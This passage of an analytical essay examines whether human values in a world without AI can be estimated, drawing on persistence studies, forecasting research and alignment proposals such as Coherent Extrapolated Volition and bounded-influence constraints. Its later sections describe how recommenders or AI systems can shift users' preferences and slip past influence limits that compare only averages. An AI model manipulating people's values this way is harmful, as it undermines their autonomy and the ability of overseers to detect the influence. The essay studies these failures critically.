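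Standard methods then greatly overstate the evidence. Researchers usually divide an estimated effect by its standard error and take a ratio above about 2 as a sign that the result isn't just chance. Suppose a study of 1,000 towns finds a ratio of 6. If the towns fall into 50 equal regions, and towns in the same region are nearly identical, the study effectively has only 50 independent observations. The standard error should be √20, or about 4.5, times larger, which reduces the ratio to 1.3, a result chance could easily produce.

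In *Understanding Persistence*, Kelly applied three simple checks for such geographic patterns to 25 studies from leading journals. The estimated effects typically fell by more than half, and most of the well-known results lost statistical significance. In *The Standard Errors of Persistence*, Conley and Kelly (2024) apply a new statistical method to the problem and still suspect that the large figures in this literature come from failing to allow for these patterns.

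These checks can also remove a real effect. If hostility to Jews did survive for centuries, it probably spread between neighbouring towns and became a feature of whole regions, so a method that strips out regional patterns would remove it too. Kelly's results show that many of the studies offer much weaker evidence than they seemed to, but they don't show that attitudes fade. The German surveys are better evidence of persistence over a generation, because researchers could interview the parents and their children.

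### Persistence cuts both ways

If people pass on most of their outlook to their children, much of what Americans valued in 2022 would remain in every eligible history in 2052, little more than one generation after the divergence point. This persistence might keep the histories from moving very far apart, making it easier to know what people would have valued without AI.

But parents also pass on whatever their generation picked up by accident. In Strasbourg, the town council protected the Jewish residents until the guilds overthrew it in February 1349, and a massacre followed within days. If the council had held on a little longer, the town might have avoided a pogrom. If Voigtländer and Voth are right, accidents like that could still have influenced how people voted in the twentieth century. Such accidents matter for longer in societies that hand down their values more faithfully.

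Whether persistence narrows or widens the spread depends on how easily new events change people. A community that resists new influences will stay close to where it began, but one that a crisis can change in a week, and that then keeps the change for generations, is strongly path-dependent. The German gap closed quickly for a decade and then hardly at all, perhaps because some attitudes returned to a common level soon after reunification while others stayed where communism, or something older, had left them.

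### Neighbours are not separate runs

In 1888 the anthropologist Edward Tylor presented a comparison of marriage customs in several hundred societies. Francis Galton, who chaired the meeting, asked how many of the societies had copied their customs from one another. The same question applies to every comparison of societies since. Most East Germans, for example, could watch West German television, and British ships and diplomats carried abolition abroad. In Jackson and Medvedev's surveys, geographic proximity became a better predictor of similar values over time, so countries were converging with their neighbours even while the world as a whole diverged.

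Contact of this kind makes societies more alike than separate histories would be. Suppose each of two countries has a spread of s points, and the accidents that move their opinion have a correlation of r because news, films and wars reach both. If they start level, the typical difference between them is

s√(2(1 − r)).

If the spread is 10 points and the countries have no contact, the typical difference between them is about 14 points. With a correlation of 0.8, it is only about 6. A researcher who observed that 6-point difference and treated the countries as independent runs would estimate the spread at about 4.5 points, less than half its true size.

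Different starting points cause the opposite error, because they can be mistaken for drift. East and West Germans disagreed about left-wing parties before the border existed, and Canada and Hong Kong never had the same values, so some of the distance between them has nothing to do with drift. Two histories of the United States, one with ChatGPT and one without, would start out identical and have no contact with each other. To estimate the gap between them from a gap between real countries, a researcher would have to subtract the initial differences and add back the effect of decades of contact. For most questions about values, nobody has measured either amount.

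## Forecasting records and expert judgement

Suppose that in mid-November 2022 somebody had asked forecasters what share of Americans would favour assisted dying in 2052 if nobody put general-purpose AI into public use before the end of that year. Two weeks later OpenAI released ChatGPT, so the condition failed and nobody could ever score the answers. Asking today what Americans would have thought in 2052 without AI calls for the same forecast and has the same problem. But we can look at how people have done on forecasts that could be scored.

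A failed forecast shows ignorance, but not whether the answer was merely unknown or depended on chance. Before Edmond Halley argued in 1705 that the comet of 1682 would return, astronomers couldn't predict the return of any comet, although gravity had almost completely determined when this one would come back. People who bet on roulette numbers also fail to predict the result, but because it depends on chance.

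If forecasts improve as people learn more about a subject, that suggests earlier failures came from ignorance rather than chance. Astronomers, for example, got better at predicting comets once they understood orbits. Gamblers don't improve by studying earlier spins of a roulette wheel, because the results are down to chance. A lack of improvement isn't conclusive, though, since a field may still lack the theory it needs, as the study of comets did before Halley.

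### Borders and bombs

The best-known test of political forecasters is the psychologist Philip Tetlock's *Expert Political Judgment* (2005), which mostly covered events one to five years ahead. Experts struggled to beat well-informed people from other fields, and they had trouble beating simple extrapolation on changes of leader, policy and the economy. Everybody's accuracy fell as the events became more distant. In *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics* (2023), Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues reject the common claim that the book showed experts do no better than chimpanzees throwing darts.

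The 2023 study scores some longer forecasts that Tetlock had collected on the side. In 1988 he asked 13 people, and in 1997 another 34, how likely particular countries were to declare themselves nuclear powers within 5, 10 and 25 years. The 1997 group also estimated the chance that particular borders would change or regions would break away. They spent only about a minute on each country.

Tetlock and colleagues score each forecast by squaring the difference between the probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. This is the *Brier score*, and lower is better. A forecaster who says 90% scores 0.01 if the event happens and 0.81 if it doesn't, while someone who always says 50% scores 0.25. The table compares the experts' average scores with those of a rule that assigns every country the rate of change that actually occurred, which nobody knew at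 the time.

| Years ahead | Nuclear status: experts | Nuclear status: rule | Borders: experts | Borders: rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.06 | 0.09 |
| 10 | 0.03 | 0.09 | 0.07 | 0.11 |
| 25 | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.15 | 0.17 |

Specialists in nuclear proliferation forecast their subject better than the other forecasters did, but specialists in border disputes had no such advantage. On 25-year forecasts, the nuclear specialists' error was half that of the rule, while the border specialists' error was only about an eighth lower than the rule's.

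A follow-up by the same team, *Exploring the limits on Meliorism* (2024), instead measures how often forecasters gave a higher probability to a randomly chosen case in which a change happened than to one in which it didn't. Guessing would get this right half the time. The nuclear experts got it right 98% of the time at five years and 97% at twenty-five. On borders, the figure fell from 86% at five years to 75% at twenty-five.

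Tetlock and colleagues adopt the political scientist Daniel Treisman's explanation that long-range forecasts work where causes are regular. To build nuclear weapons, a country needs certain technology and a government willing to put up with sanctions, so a forecaster knows what to look for. But borders change for many local reasons. That could mean chance plays a large role in border disputes, or that nobody has understood them yet.

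The border forecasters knew roughly how much would change. Their 25-year probabilities averaged about 20%, and 23% of the cases ended in a change. They were much less able to say which borders would move. Someone asked about America without AI could similarly have a fair idea of how often public opinion reverses over thirty years but little idea of which opinions would have reversed.

Tetlock and colleagues deliberately chose topics that change slowly, so these results don't come from a fair sample of political questions. They call it far-fetched that anyone could name the American president 25 years ahead. They also project the errors further, and expect that shortly after the fifty-year mark, border forecasts will be no better than saying 50% every time. This projection is a curve fitted to results at only three horizons, so it is a guess about 2072 and gives very little information about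 2122.

### Scores from a single history

A forecaster's score also depends on how events happen to turn out. On average, the nuclear experts gave Iran a 52% chance of becoming a declared nuclear power within 25 years, and it didn't become one. If Iran had tested a bomb in 2015, the experts' record would look slightly better. If that test had then led several Arab states to build bombs too, their record would look much worse, even though their 1997 forecasts would have been the same.

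Nuclear war is an even clearer case. In 1997 the proliferation experts put the chance of one within 25 years at 11%, and the other forecasters put it at 18%. There was no war, so the experts scored better. But even if the true risk had been 5% a year, there would still have been about a 28% chance (0.95^25) of no war in 25 years. As Tetlock and colleagues say, we can't tell whether the annual risk was 5% and we were lucky, or a billion times smaller.

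Small risks also add up faster than people expect. If an event has probability f each year, and the years are independent, the probability that it happens at least once in T years is

1 − (1 − f)^T.

A religious revival with a 1% chance of starting in any year has about a 5% chance of starting within five years, 26% within thirty and 63% within a hundred. Tetlock's forecasters raised their estimates for longer periods, but when their five-year estimate was 10% or more, they usually raised it by less than a constant yearly risk would imply. Some may have had reasons to expect the risk to change. People who imagine American values in 2122 probably make the same mistake by leaving out upheavals that are unlikely in any one year but likely over a century.

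### Forecasts of moral opinion

In *Insights into the accuracy of social scientists' forecasts of societal change*, Grossmann, Rotella and colleagues (2023) asked social scientists to predict matters that they study, which are closer to values than borders and bombs are. In the first of two tournaments, 86 teams received past data and submitted 359 sets of monthly forecasts for the following year. The subjects included political ideology, polarisation, life satisfaction, racial bias and the mood of social media.

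On average, the social scientists were no more accurate than simple statistical rules or the combined guesses of 802 members of the public. One of these rules, the *random walk*, predicts that the next value will equal the last one. Teams did better if they had worked on the subject, came from several disciplines, used simple models and relied on past data.

A forecaster who only ties with the rule "much the same as last month" may still be close to the truth, because that rule is hard to beat when a quantity moves slowly. So the survey figure from late 2022 is a good guide to what the 2023 figure would have been without AI, even for someone who can't explain the 2022 figure.

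Over several years, it helps to know the direction of travel. Strimling, Vartanova and Eriksson (2022), in *Predicting how US public opinion on moral issues will change from 2018*, tested three methods on 63 moral questions from the General Social Survey, a long-running American poll. They pretended to stand in an earlier year and predicted the results for 2018:

- The first method assumes that opinion won't change.
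- The second extends each opinion's past trend.
- The third uses what they call *argument advantage*. Their theory is that liberals and conservatives both accept arguments about harm, fairness and liberty, while mainly conservatives accept arguments about authority and purity. An opinion that people can easily defend with the widely accepted kinds should therefore gain support, and the larger its advantage, the faster it should gain.

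The table gives the typical error in percentage points, which is the square root of the mean squared error that Strimling and colleagues report.

| Starting year | No change | Past trend | Argument advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2.9 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| 2014 | 4.8 | 4.3 | 3.9 |
| 2012 | 6.7 | 5.3 | 5.0 |
| 2010 | 6.7 | 5.3 | 4.5 |

These errors also give a rough ceiling on the spread for horizons like 2027. They include any effect of chance on American opinion between 2010 and 2018, along with sampling noise in the polls and flaws in the method. So for a typical question in this set, eight years of accidents probably moved opinion by no more than about five points. This ceiling doesn't cover a rare shock that could have hit in those years and didn't, and it could be too low for a particular question such as assisted dying.

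Hindsight may have influenced the argument-advantage figures. Strimling and colleagues tested the method on a period that had already passed, using argument ratings collected years after 2010. People may find it easier to defend gay marriage in terms of fairness because its supporters have been winning. However, those who hold an opinion and those who reject it rate its advantage about equally, which is some evidence against this bias. The trend column avoids the problem because it uses only earlier polls.

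If the theory is right, there is reason to expect opinion to move in the same direction in different histories, including those without AI, because the arguments would push the same way in each. Suppose argument advantage makes the odds of favouring assisted dying grow by 3% a year. Starting from 70% in 2022, support would reach 73% in 2027 and 85% in 2052. The effect of the arguments accumulates, like the steady push in the toy model of opinion, while the effects of single events fade, so Strimling and colleagues expect their method to do better over long periods than short ones. Treisman similarly found that the effect of economic development on democracy is easier to predict in the long run than in the short run.

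Few forecasts of values have been tested over a longer period. Inglehart's is probably the best. In 1971 he predicted that Western Europe would move towards self-expression as people who had grown up in post-war security replaced their elders. In *Changing Values among Western Publics from 1970 to 2006* (2008), he reported that this had happened. In 1970, people who put order and stable prices first heavily outnumbered those who put self-expression first, but by 2006 the two groups were about equal. Inglehart was assessing his own forecast, and he had predicted a direction without a precise figure. Still, his forecast about the values of whole societies held up for 35 years, through an oil crisis and the end of the Cold War.

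We can't say how typical this success is. Open Philanthropy's *How accurate do long-range (≥10yr) forecasts tend to be* explains that old forecasts are often too vague to mark right or wrong, and even precise ones become hard to check if an agency stops collecting the relevant figures. Strimling and colleagues have recorded predictions for 102 opinions up to 2030, which will allow a proper twelve-year test.

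### AI forecasters

Language models now make forecasts, and they have improved quickly. GPT-4 took part in a tournament on the forecasting site Metaculus between July and October 2023. It did worse than the median of the human forecasters, and not detectably better than answering 50% to every question. By October 2025 the best model on ForecastBench, a test run by the Forecasting Research Institute, had an adjusted Brier score of about 0.10. *Superforecasters*, people with outstanding records in earlier tournaments, scored better, at about 0.08. The institute projected that models would catch up around late 2026.

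Language models have a short forecasting record. ForecastBench, which tests their forecasts, began only in 2024. GPT-4 came out in March 2023, so nobody can check a ten-year forecast by it before 2033. Giving today's models old questions doesn't solve this, because a model asked to predict 2010 from the standpoint of 1985 has already been trained on text about 2010. Researchers could train a model only on text from before 1985, but it would have much less to learn from.

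Even a perfect forecaster could give only probabilities for 2052, as with a die that has not been rolled. If half of the eligible histories without AI have a majority in favour of assisted dying, the best possible answer is 50%.

### Which alternatives experts accept

Anyone who answers a question about a world without AI relies on a sense of which alternatives were realistic. Tetlock tested that sense in surveys published from 1998 onwards, and in experiments with Lebow reported in *Poking Counterfactual Holes in Covering Laws* (2001).

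In the surveys, he asked specialists how strongly they believed certain general theories of world politics, then described alternative pasts that conflicted with those theories. One theory holds that when a state threatens to become too powerful, others unite and stop it, so Hitler was bound to lose. One conflicting alternative was that Germany would have won the Battle of Britain if Göring had kept attacking British airfields and radar stations.

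An expert who dislikes this claim can deny that Göring might have kept to those targets, deny that doing so would have won him the battle, or accept both points and say that Germany would have lost the war anyway. Believers in the theory raised all three objections more than other experts did. They used the last one most and seldom denied that the initial change could have happened.

Someone with good grounds for a theory also has grounds to doubt stories that contradict it, so these objections aren't necessarily biased. But Tetlock found that they were more common among experts who scored high on *need for closure*, a dislike of leaving questions open. The objections therefore seem to come more from temperament than from evidence, although this doesn't show which side was right about Hitler.

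Experts became more willing to accept alternative pasts in which their failed forecasts would have come true. For example, those who had predicted in 1988 that the Soviet Communist Party would become more authoritarian over the next five years tended to say that they had nearly been right, because the hardliners' coup of 1991 had almost succeeded. On a nine-point scale, experts rated the soundness of their original analysis between 6.5 and 7.6 when their forecasts had come true and between 6.3 and 7.1 when they had failed, depending on the subject.

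The final objection to the story about Göring is easy to use against nearly any claim about AI. A follower of Inglehart can accept that a religious revival might have begun in the 2030s without AI, but reply that it would have faded by 2052. Someone impressed by the Music Lab experiments can answer that it would have grown. The forecasters of 1988 had to explain what happened in 1991, but these two will never have a result to explain, because nobody can observe the world without AI.

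### Two questions about Cuba

In October 1962 the United States and the Soviet Union came close to war over Soviet missiles in Cuba. Lebow describes an experiment in which he and Tetlock asked foreign-policy experts about the crisis in two ways. They asked when some kind of peaceful ending became inevitable, and when all the more violent endings became impossible.

Peace must have become inevitable at the same moment that war became impossible, since the crisis had to end either peacefully or violently. Yet the experts gave systematically different answers to the two questions, even though these were almost side by side in the questionnaire. They saw substantially more room for chance when asked about the violent endings. A historian who says that peace became inevitable on 26 October but war didn't become impossible until the 28th is saying that for two days peace was certain and war could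 still have broken out.

In their 2001 experiments, Tetlock and Lebow asked experts to estimate, for each day of the crisis, how likely it was to end peacefully or violently. One group of 34 first had to divide the violent endings into smaller sets, which psychologists call *unpacking*. They separated fighting that stayed around Cuba from fighting that spread, then endings with fewer than 100 casualties from those with more, and finally conventional wars from nuclear ones. These experts thought violence remained possible until later in the crisis than did experts who considered the violent endings as a whole.

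Unpacking can draw attention to possibilities that experts have overlooked. An expert who knows that the crisis ended peacefully may never have thought about how a shot at one ship could have led to a small naval battle. But unpacking also causes mistakes, because a detailed story is easier to picture, and people tend to treat what they can picture as likely. In an experiment from the early 1980s, Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman found that forecasters thought the United States was more likely to break off relations with the Soviet Union after a Soviet invasion of Poland than for any reason at all. That cannot be right, because each added detail can only make a story less probable, as with Lebow's story about Mozart.

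Tetlock and Lebow found that experts with a low need for closure changed their estimates the most after unpacking alternative outcomes into more specific scenarios, and that their probabilities were more likely to add up to more than 100%. Open-mindedness made them less likely to see the past as inevitable, but more willing to believe too many alternatives at once.

### Asking about a world without AI

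The same thing could easily happen with values. Suppose a sociologist says that without AI there would have been an 85% chance of a majority for assisted dying in 2052, which leaves 15% for everything else. We then ask her separately about five ways support might have collapsed: a religious revival, a scandal at a clinic, a campaign by disabled people, a hostile court or a long depression. She gives each an 8% chance of being the main reason for a majority against. Those add up to 40%, which with her original 85% makes 125%.

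At least one of her answers must be wrong, but we can't tell which from the arithmetic. She may have forgotten about disabled campaigners when she said 85%, or found the scandal at the clinic too easy to imagine. If the five figures are right, the chance of a majority is at most 60%. If we had asked only the first question, she would have sounded confident about a single outcome, and if we had asked only about the collapses, she might have concluded that almost anything could have happened. The wording of the questions produced both impressions, and neither shows how far apart the eligible histories are.

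It therefore makes sense to ask the question both ways and publish both answers. For 2023 the two answers should be close, because it is hard to think of five ways national opinion could collapse within a year. For 2052 an honest answer might be "between 60% and 85%", and anyone who gives a single figure should be able to say which collapses they considered.

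## What alignment proposals do when the counterfactual blurs

A sociologist can stop at an estimate, such as a 60% to 85% chance that a majority would have supported assisted dying in 2052, but an AI system that acts on people's values has to choose an action, even if the action is to wait. Several alignment proposals would have such a system follow an imagined course of human values, or stay close to one. These proposals need a rule for what the system does when the imagined courses differ.

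### What people would want if they knew more

Eliezer Yudkowsky (2004), in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, asked what goal to give an AI far more capable than people. He starts with an example in which Fred asks for box A because he thinks it contains a diamond. The diamond is in box B, so in one sense Fred wants box B, and Yudkowsky calls this Fred's *volition*. He proposes that the AI act on the volition of humanity, meaning what people would want if they were better informed, could think faster, were more like the people they hope to be, and had spent longer developing together.

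This "if" clause describes improved people rather than a world without ChatGPT, but it involves a similar stretch of history. In the ideal version of the calculation, someone receives new knowledge, thinks for a year, and grows up for another fifty years while arguing with other people, so accidents could change the result at any point over those decades.

The essay names three quantities that describe how such a calculation can go wrong:

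- *Spread* is high when someone's volition is unpredictable, for instance if there is a 30% chance that you will want a banana tomorrow.
- *Muddle* is self-contradiction. You wouldn't want the banana if you got it, but you would complain if you didn't.
- *Distance* is how hard it would be to explain your volition to you as you are now. At a short distance you would readily agree, and at a long one you would find it incomprehensible.

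"Spread" has a broader meaning here than in the climate models and the toy model of opinion, because it includes ignorance. Whether you will want the banana may depend on a quantum event, on a fact that nobody has checked, or on a calculation that takes too long. More research could settle the unchecked fact and more computing power could finish the calculation, but neither would help predict the quantum event.

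When spread is high, the system should leave options open and wait for people to decide. Reasons for doing something also weaken faster with spread and distance than reasons for preventing something. Suppose there is an 80% chance that people in the very distant future will value cheesecake enormously, for reasons we can't understand. Yudkowsky thinks this may not justify encouraging people to fill their lives with cheesecake now, but it probably justifies stopping anyone from destroying existing cheesecakes.

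If spread and muddle are too great for any useful answer, the system must leave the problem pending and call a programmer, suspend itself, or shut down in a controlled way, rather than guess. He writes that the attempt "must fail visibly and safely". He also accepts that humanity may not want anything in this sense, and that quantum uncertainty may make the answer indefinite even in principle, not just unknown.

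It is harder to tell how often the system would have to stop. In one example, an approximate calculation gives 99% confidence that a perfect calculation would find between 78% and 82% of people agreeing with some proposition. On a bell curve, that range implies a standard deviation of about 0.8 percentage points. In the toy model, where chance moves opinion by about a point a year, opinion varies that much between histories after seven months. For the range to be that narrow after fifty years of growing up, those years would have to bring people together much more than ordinary history does.

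Yudkowsky thinks that extrapolating what people would want if they were better informed and better people might reduce spread, the unpredictability of the result. Some disagreements rest on factual mistakes, which better-informed people wouldn't make. Someone who can't choose between Detroit and Salt Lake City might predictably move to Australia if he were a nicer person. But Yudkowsky grants that the wish to be better can also increase spread, because a person who is unsure what kind of person to become may make hundreds of later choices differently.

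He would let designers try a few definitions of what humanity wants, for example by looking further ahead, to find one that people agree on. This is risky, since anyone who tries enough definitions will eventually find agreement by luck. If each has a 5% chance of producing false agreement, the risk is about 10% after two attempts and 64% after twenty. He therefore restricts the search to a handful of options, and says that if none works, the system should fail.

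Yudkowsky predicted at the start of the essay that it would be obsolete within weeks. In an added note, he says that this took two days, though the text "isn't too far from the mark". He had decided that he was confusing a first procedure for asking people what they want with a pleasant world to live in afterwards. He moved his rules about agreement and influence from the procedure to the world that follows, because they could make a bad first procedure too hard to replace. The ban on forcing an answer still appears in the questions and answers at the end of the essay.

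### Ten steps with a recommender

Software that recommends videos or articles offers a smaller problem of the same kind. If a company trains a recommender to hold people's attention over a long period, the software has an incentive to change their tastes, because some tastes are easier to satisfy than others. Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, propose a way to estimate such changes before anyone uses the recommender:

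1. Collect records of what earlier recommenders showed people and what they picked.
2. Train a model to infer from these records what a person prefers now and will prefer next. This requires an assumption about how preferences lead to choices.
3. Give the model a list of items from the new recommender, simulate the person's choice, and add both to the record.
4. Repeat this many times to get a range of preferences that the person might develop.

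The result is a small ensemble of one person's possible futures. To judge whether the new recommender changes people too much, Carroll and colleagues compare these futures with two baselines. One is the person's initial preferences. The other, which they call "natural preference shifts", is how those preferences would develop if the recommender chose items at random. They would prefer to know how someone would change with access to everything and unlimited ability to take it in, but nobody can collect data on such a person.

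Random recommendations are a rough substitute for having no recommender, but random answers from ChatGPT would not be a substitute for having no chatbot, because they would be a strange influence themselves. Even a random feed only removes the software's control over what one person is shown. It does not undo the effects recommenders have already had on her friends, her newspapers and the people who make the videos.

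The distance from a baseline depends on how much the person would have liked the same items with the baseline preferences. At each step,

gap = value of the chosen item to the person as she has become − its value to the person she would have been under the baseline.

The total distance is the sum of these gaps, averaged over the simulated futures.

All the users in the test were simulated, because nobody can observe a real person's preferences directly. Carroll and colleagues generated 10,000 sequences of ten interactions each and trained their model on 7,500 of them. They designed the simulation to reward manipulation. Users with some tastes chose less randomly than others, so a recommender could please them more reliably.

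A recommender trained for long-term engagement pushed users towards one such region. It scored 7.5 for engagement, but the same items scored −1.1 by the preferences users would have had with random recommendations. Adding penalties for departing from the two baselines lowered the engagement score by about 30%, to 5.3, and raised the other score to 4.6. The gap between the scores fell from 8.6 to 0.7.

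Those figures use the simulated users' true preferences. When Carroll and colleagues used their trained model to estimate the same quantities, they got a gap of about 3.5 instead of 8.6. The model still ranked the two recommenders correctly, which is what a company choosing between them needs. But it missed more than half of the influence after only ten steps, in a simulation much simpler than the real world. The steps also have no set length in calendar time. If each is a daily visit, the experiment covers ten days, so it provides no evidence about how well anyone could estimate a baseline for 2052.

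### Two limits that both need the long counterfactual

Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, extend this kind of comparison from recommenders to AI systems in general. They argue that people's preferences form partly through interaction with technology, so an AI system can't avoid influencing them, and that designers should limit the influence. One of their five proposed constraints, *bounded influence*, compares people's preferences under the AI system's actual policy with their preferences under a baseline policy. (A policy here is a rule for what the system does in each situation.)

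Let θ(t) stand for a person's preferences at time t, and let d measure the distance between two sets of preferences. The divergence at time t is

Δ(t) = d(average θ(t) under the AI's policy, average θ(t) under the baseline policy).

The first limit is on the total over the whole period, from time 0 to time T:

Δ(0) + Δ(1) + … + Δ(T) ≤ B.

The second applies at every step:

Δ(t) ≤ δ for each t.

Kanwal and Tran present the first as a limit on how much a system changes people and the second as a limit on how fast. Both need a long counterfactual, because Δ(t) is the entire gap that has built up by time t, not the part added since the previous step. To apply even the second limit in 2052, we would have to know what people's average preferences would have been that year under the baseline.

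Suppose an AI system raises support for assisted dying by one point a year, the effect doesn't fade, and δ is two points. The system breaks the supposed speed limit in the third year, when the gap reaches three points, even though the speed never changes. The cumulative limit is odd too, because a gap that jumps to five points and stays there adds five to the total every year. The total reaches 100 after twenty years, although people's preferences moved only once.

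A true speed limit would start the baseline again from the present at every step:

push(t) = d(average θ(t + 1) under the AI's policy, average θ(t + 1) under the baseline policy), with both starting from people as they are at time t.

This needs a counterfactual only one step long. If the step is a year, the question is what people would think next year if the system behaved differently from now on, which randomised trials can partly answer. But we can't work out the eventual gap from the yearly pushes alone, because it also depends on how much of the gap fades each year. Thirty yearly pushes of one point produce a gap of 30 points if nothing fades, but only about 9.6 points if a tenth of the gap fades each year.

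Both of the original limits also miss changes in spread, because they compare averages. If support stays at 70% in every history under the baseline, but the AI system sends half of the histories to 40% and the other half to 100%, the average is still 70%, so Δ is zero and the system passes. Researchers could instead use the *Wasserstein distance*, the average distance they would have to move one set of histories to turn it into the other. Here it is 30 points. Kanwal and Tran mention this measure for preferences expressed as probabilities, but their formula averages the histories first. To detect the problem, researchers would have to apply the measure to the whole ensemble of histories.

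*Constructive Alignment* is a sketch, with no experiment and no values for B or δ. It also doesn't specify a single baseline. For many systems the baseline could be doing as little as possible, while for a teaching program it could be a human tutor. Kanwal and Tran concede that a baseline of no intervention suits some cases badly, such as addiction, where a person's existing preferences may harm her if she is left alone.

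### When AI and values change together

Every such baseline assumes that we can remove the AI and still describe how human values would develop. An advanced system might make that impossible. It would learn what people want and act on it, the results would change what people want, and the system would then learn from the changed people. Society would also depend on the AI for medicine, work and schools, so asking how the same society's values would develop without it would be far-fetched.

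If an AI system had run a hospital's rota, records and diagnoses for twenty years, switching it off would throw the hospital into crisis. We would learn little from that about what its nurses would think if AI had never influenced them. Instead, as with Elster's America without railroads, we would have to start the counterfactual at an earlier date and accept that it would contain a different hospital with a partly different nursing staff.

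The coupling doesn't by itself make the baseline meaningless, though. The ocean and the atmosphere constantly affect each other, and climate scientists can still simulate both without the added greenhouse gases. Coupling causes trouble when the "if" clause removes one part but keeps something that only that part made possible. The objection is weak for November 2022, when hardly anything yet depended on chatbots, but it could be very strong for a system that estimates in 2052 what people would want from then on without it.

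Coupling can also change the spread. In the version of the toy model where each year chance moves opinion by about a point and a tenth of any deviation from 70% fades, the spread after thirty years is 2.3 points. If an AI system learns the prevailing view and repeats it to people, adding back 5% of the deviation each year, deviations fade more slowly and the spread is 3.1 points. If the system adds back 15%, deviations grow by 5% a year and the spread is about 13 points.

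These invented percentages illustrate a kind of influence that is easy to miss. The system favours neither side on assisted dying, so average support across histories remains 70%. Neither of Kanwal and Tran's limits would detect any influence, although the system has made it much harder to predict where any one country will end up.

### Couldn't a superintelligence work it out?

Greater intelligence can improve some predictions but not all of them. This weakens the reply some people make that these are only human limitations, and that a *superintelligence*, an AI far more capable than any person, might calculate how values would have developed without it. AI Impacts' *AI Safety Arguments Affected by Chaos* (2023) explains the limits of intelligence using three games. Most people already play noughts and crosses perfectly, and computers have played chess better than the best human since 1997.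 In pinball, however, no player of any intelligence can plan a shot that depends on more than a few bounces, because the motion is chaotic. A machine can beat us only by reacting faster or by keeping the ball away from the most chaotic parts of the table.

Human brains may be partly chaotic. AI Impacts reports that where neurons behave chaotically, tiny differences typically grow in less than a second. Even the most accurate physically possible copy of Ruth's brain would soon stop matching the original in those respects. Much of what she does may not depend on this chaos, since we can predict that she will turn up for work. It is also hard to prove that a system with as many parts as a brain or a market is chaotic.

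A superintelligence might still predict the statistics where exact prediction fails. For forecasts far enough ahead, a city's weather records are a better guide than a detailed simulation of its atmosphere, and something similar could hold for people. But AI Impacts warns that the probabilities themselves might shift chaotically. A superintelligence could perhaps narrow our estimate from, say, "between 60% and 85%" to "between 71% and 73%", or it might find that no one could do better than the wide range.

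Chaos is only half of the difficulty. A being with perfect measurements could overcome it, but many histories would still fit the condition "without AI". The being could calculate the share of those histories in which a majority supports assisted dying, but no further calculation would turn that share into a yes or no answer.

A worse possibility is that the system makes its prediction come true. AI Impacts points out that people can sometimes engineer chaos away, and that planners have a reason to do so, since a less chaotic world is easier to plan for. In Carroll and colleagues' simulation, the recommender earned more engagement by shifting users' preferences to ones that made their choices less random. A system that predicted human values well might have shifted our values in the same way, and its accuracy would then be no evidence that we would have held those values anyway.

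A more modest reply is that a superintelligence would notice these problems and choose a course of action that doesn't require the answer. Perhaps it would, but someone still has to say what that course of action is. There are at least four candidates, and each gives up something the original comparison was meant to provide.

### What each response gives up

The simplest response is to shorten the horizon, as in the version of the speed limit that starts again from the present. Chance events have little time to add up within a year, so the comparison is fairly reliable. But whatever the AI changed last year becomes part of this year's starting point, so a limit of one point a year permits a change of 30 points by 2052 without a single violation. Designers who shorten the horizon lose protection against slow change, which is probably the kind that people worried about AI and values have most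 in mind.

A proposal can keep its long horizon by using a distribution of possible histories instead of a single one. Researchers would compare an ensemble of histories with AI to an ensemble without it, much as climate scientists compare ensembles of simulations, and could detect changes in both the average and the spread. They could not judge the one history people live in, and they would still need a model of society, which nobody has.

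Even with such a model, the system would need a rule for turning probabilities into actions. If people favour a law in 70% of the histories without AI, following the majority would mean counting each history as a vote. But people in different histories have had no chance to argue with each other, as voters in a real country have.

The third response is to act only on what all the eligible histories share, much as a counterfactual counts as true when it holds in all of them. This is close to Yudkowsky's rule of leaving options open, and he suggests that the system might provide only "emergency first aid". Under this rule, the system doesn't act on questions where the histories disagree, and there are more of these questions as the horizon lengthens. Kanwal and Tran describe a similar but strict test by Carroll and others, which permits a policy only if it is at least as good as doing nothing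 by every set of preferences under consideration. Doing nothing always passes, and they expect the test to lead to it often.

Requiring agreement across all histories is also unworkable because the result would depend on the computing budget. Suppose that one history in a thousand contains some freak objection to a policy. A researcher who samples 100 histories has a 90% chance of finding unanimous support, but one who samples 10,000 has almost no chance. A threshold such as 95% avoids this, though someone has to choose it.

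Leaving options open is not always neutral either. If such a system had existed in 1750, and slavery survived in a fair number of the histories it considered, it would have left the law alone because the histories differed on slavery. Slaveholders would have kept their options while enslaved people had none. Yudkowsky's preference for warnings over positive commands could help, because people in many of those futures would be horrified by what their ancestors allowed. But the system would then need a reason to give some futures more weight than others.

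The last response is to judge how people's values change instead of where they end up. Several of Kanwal and Tran's other constraints work this way. One requires that the system not be expected to make people's factual beliefs less accurate from one step to the next. Another requires the system to preserve people's ability to shape their own future when it is unsure what they want. We could check some of this in the actual world, without a baseline. If a chatbot tells Ruth something false about the law on assisted dying, that is a fault whatever she would have believed in a world without chatbots.

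People who judge only the process give up any measure of how far AI has moved a society, and they have to accept any conclusion reached honestly, even one they dislike. Their tests also have gaps, since a chatbot could tell Ruth only true things and still choose which ones she hears.

Kanwal and Tran try to catch such cases by asking whether a person at the end of the period endorses how things went, but a sufficiently persuasive system could produce a person who endorses everything it did. Asking people as they were at the start would avoid this problem, but they may be poor judges too. Yudkowsky considers appointing a "Last Judge", who would see the predicted outcome and could only approve or reject it, but he worries about what such a judge would do. He supposes that most American abolitionists of 1800 would have recoiled from interracial marriage, and that some might have doubted abolition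 itself if they had seen that it would lead there.
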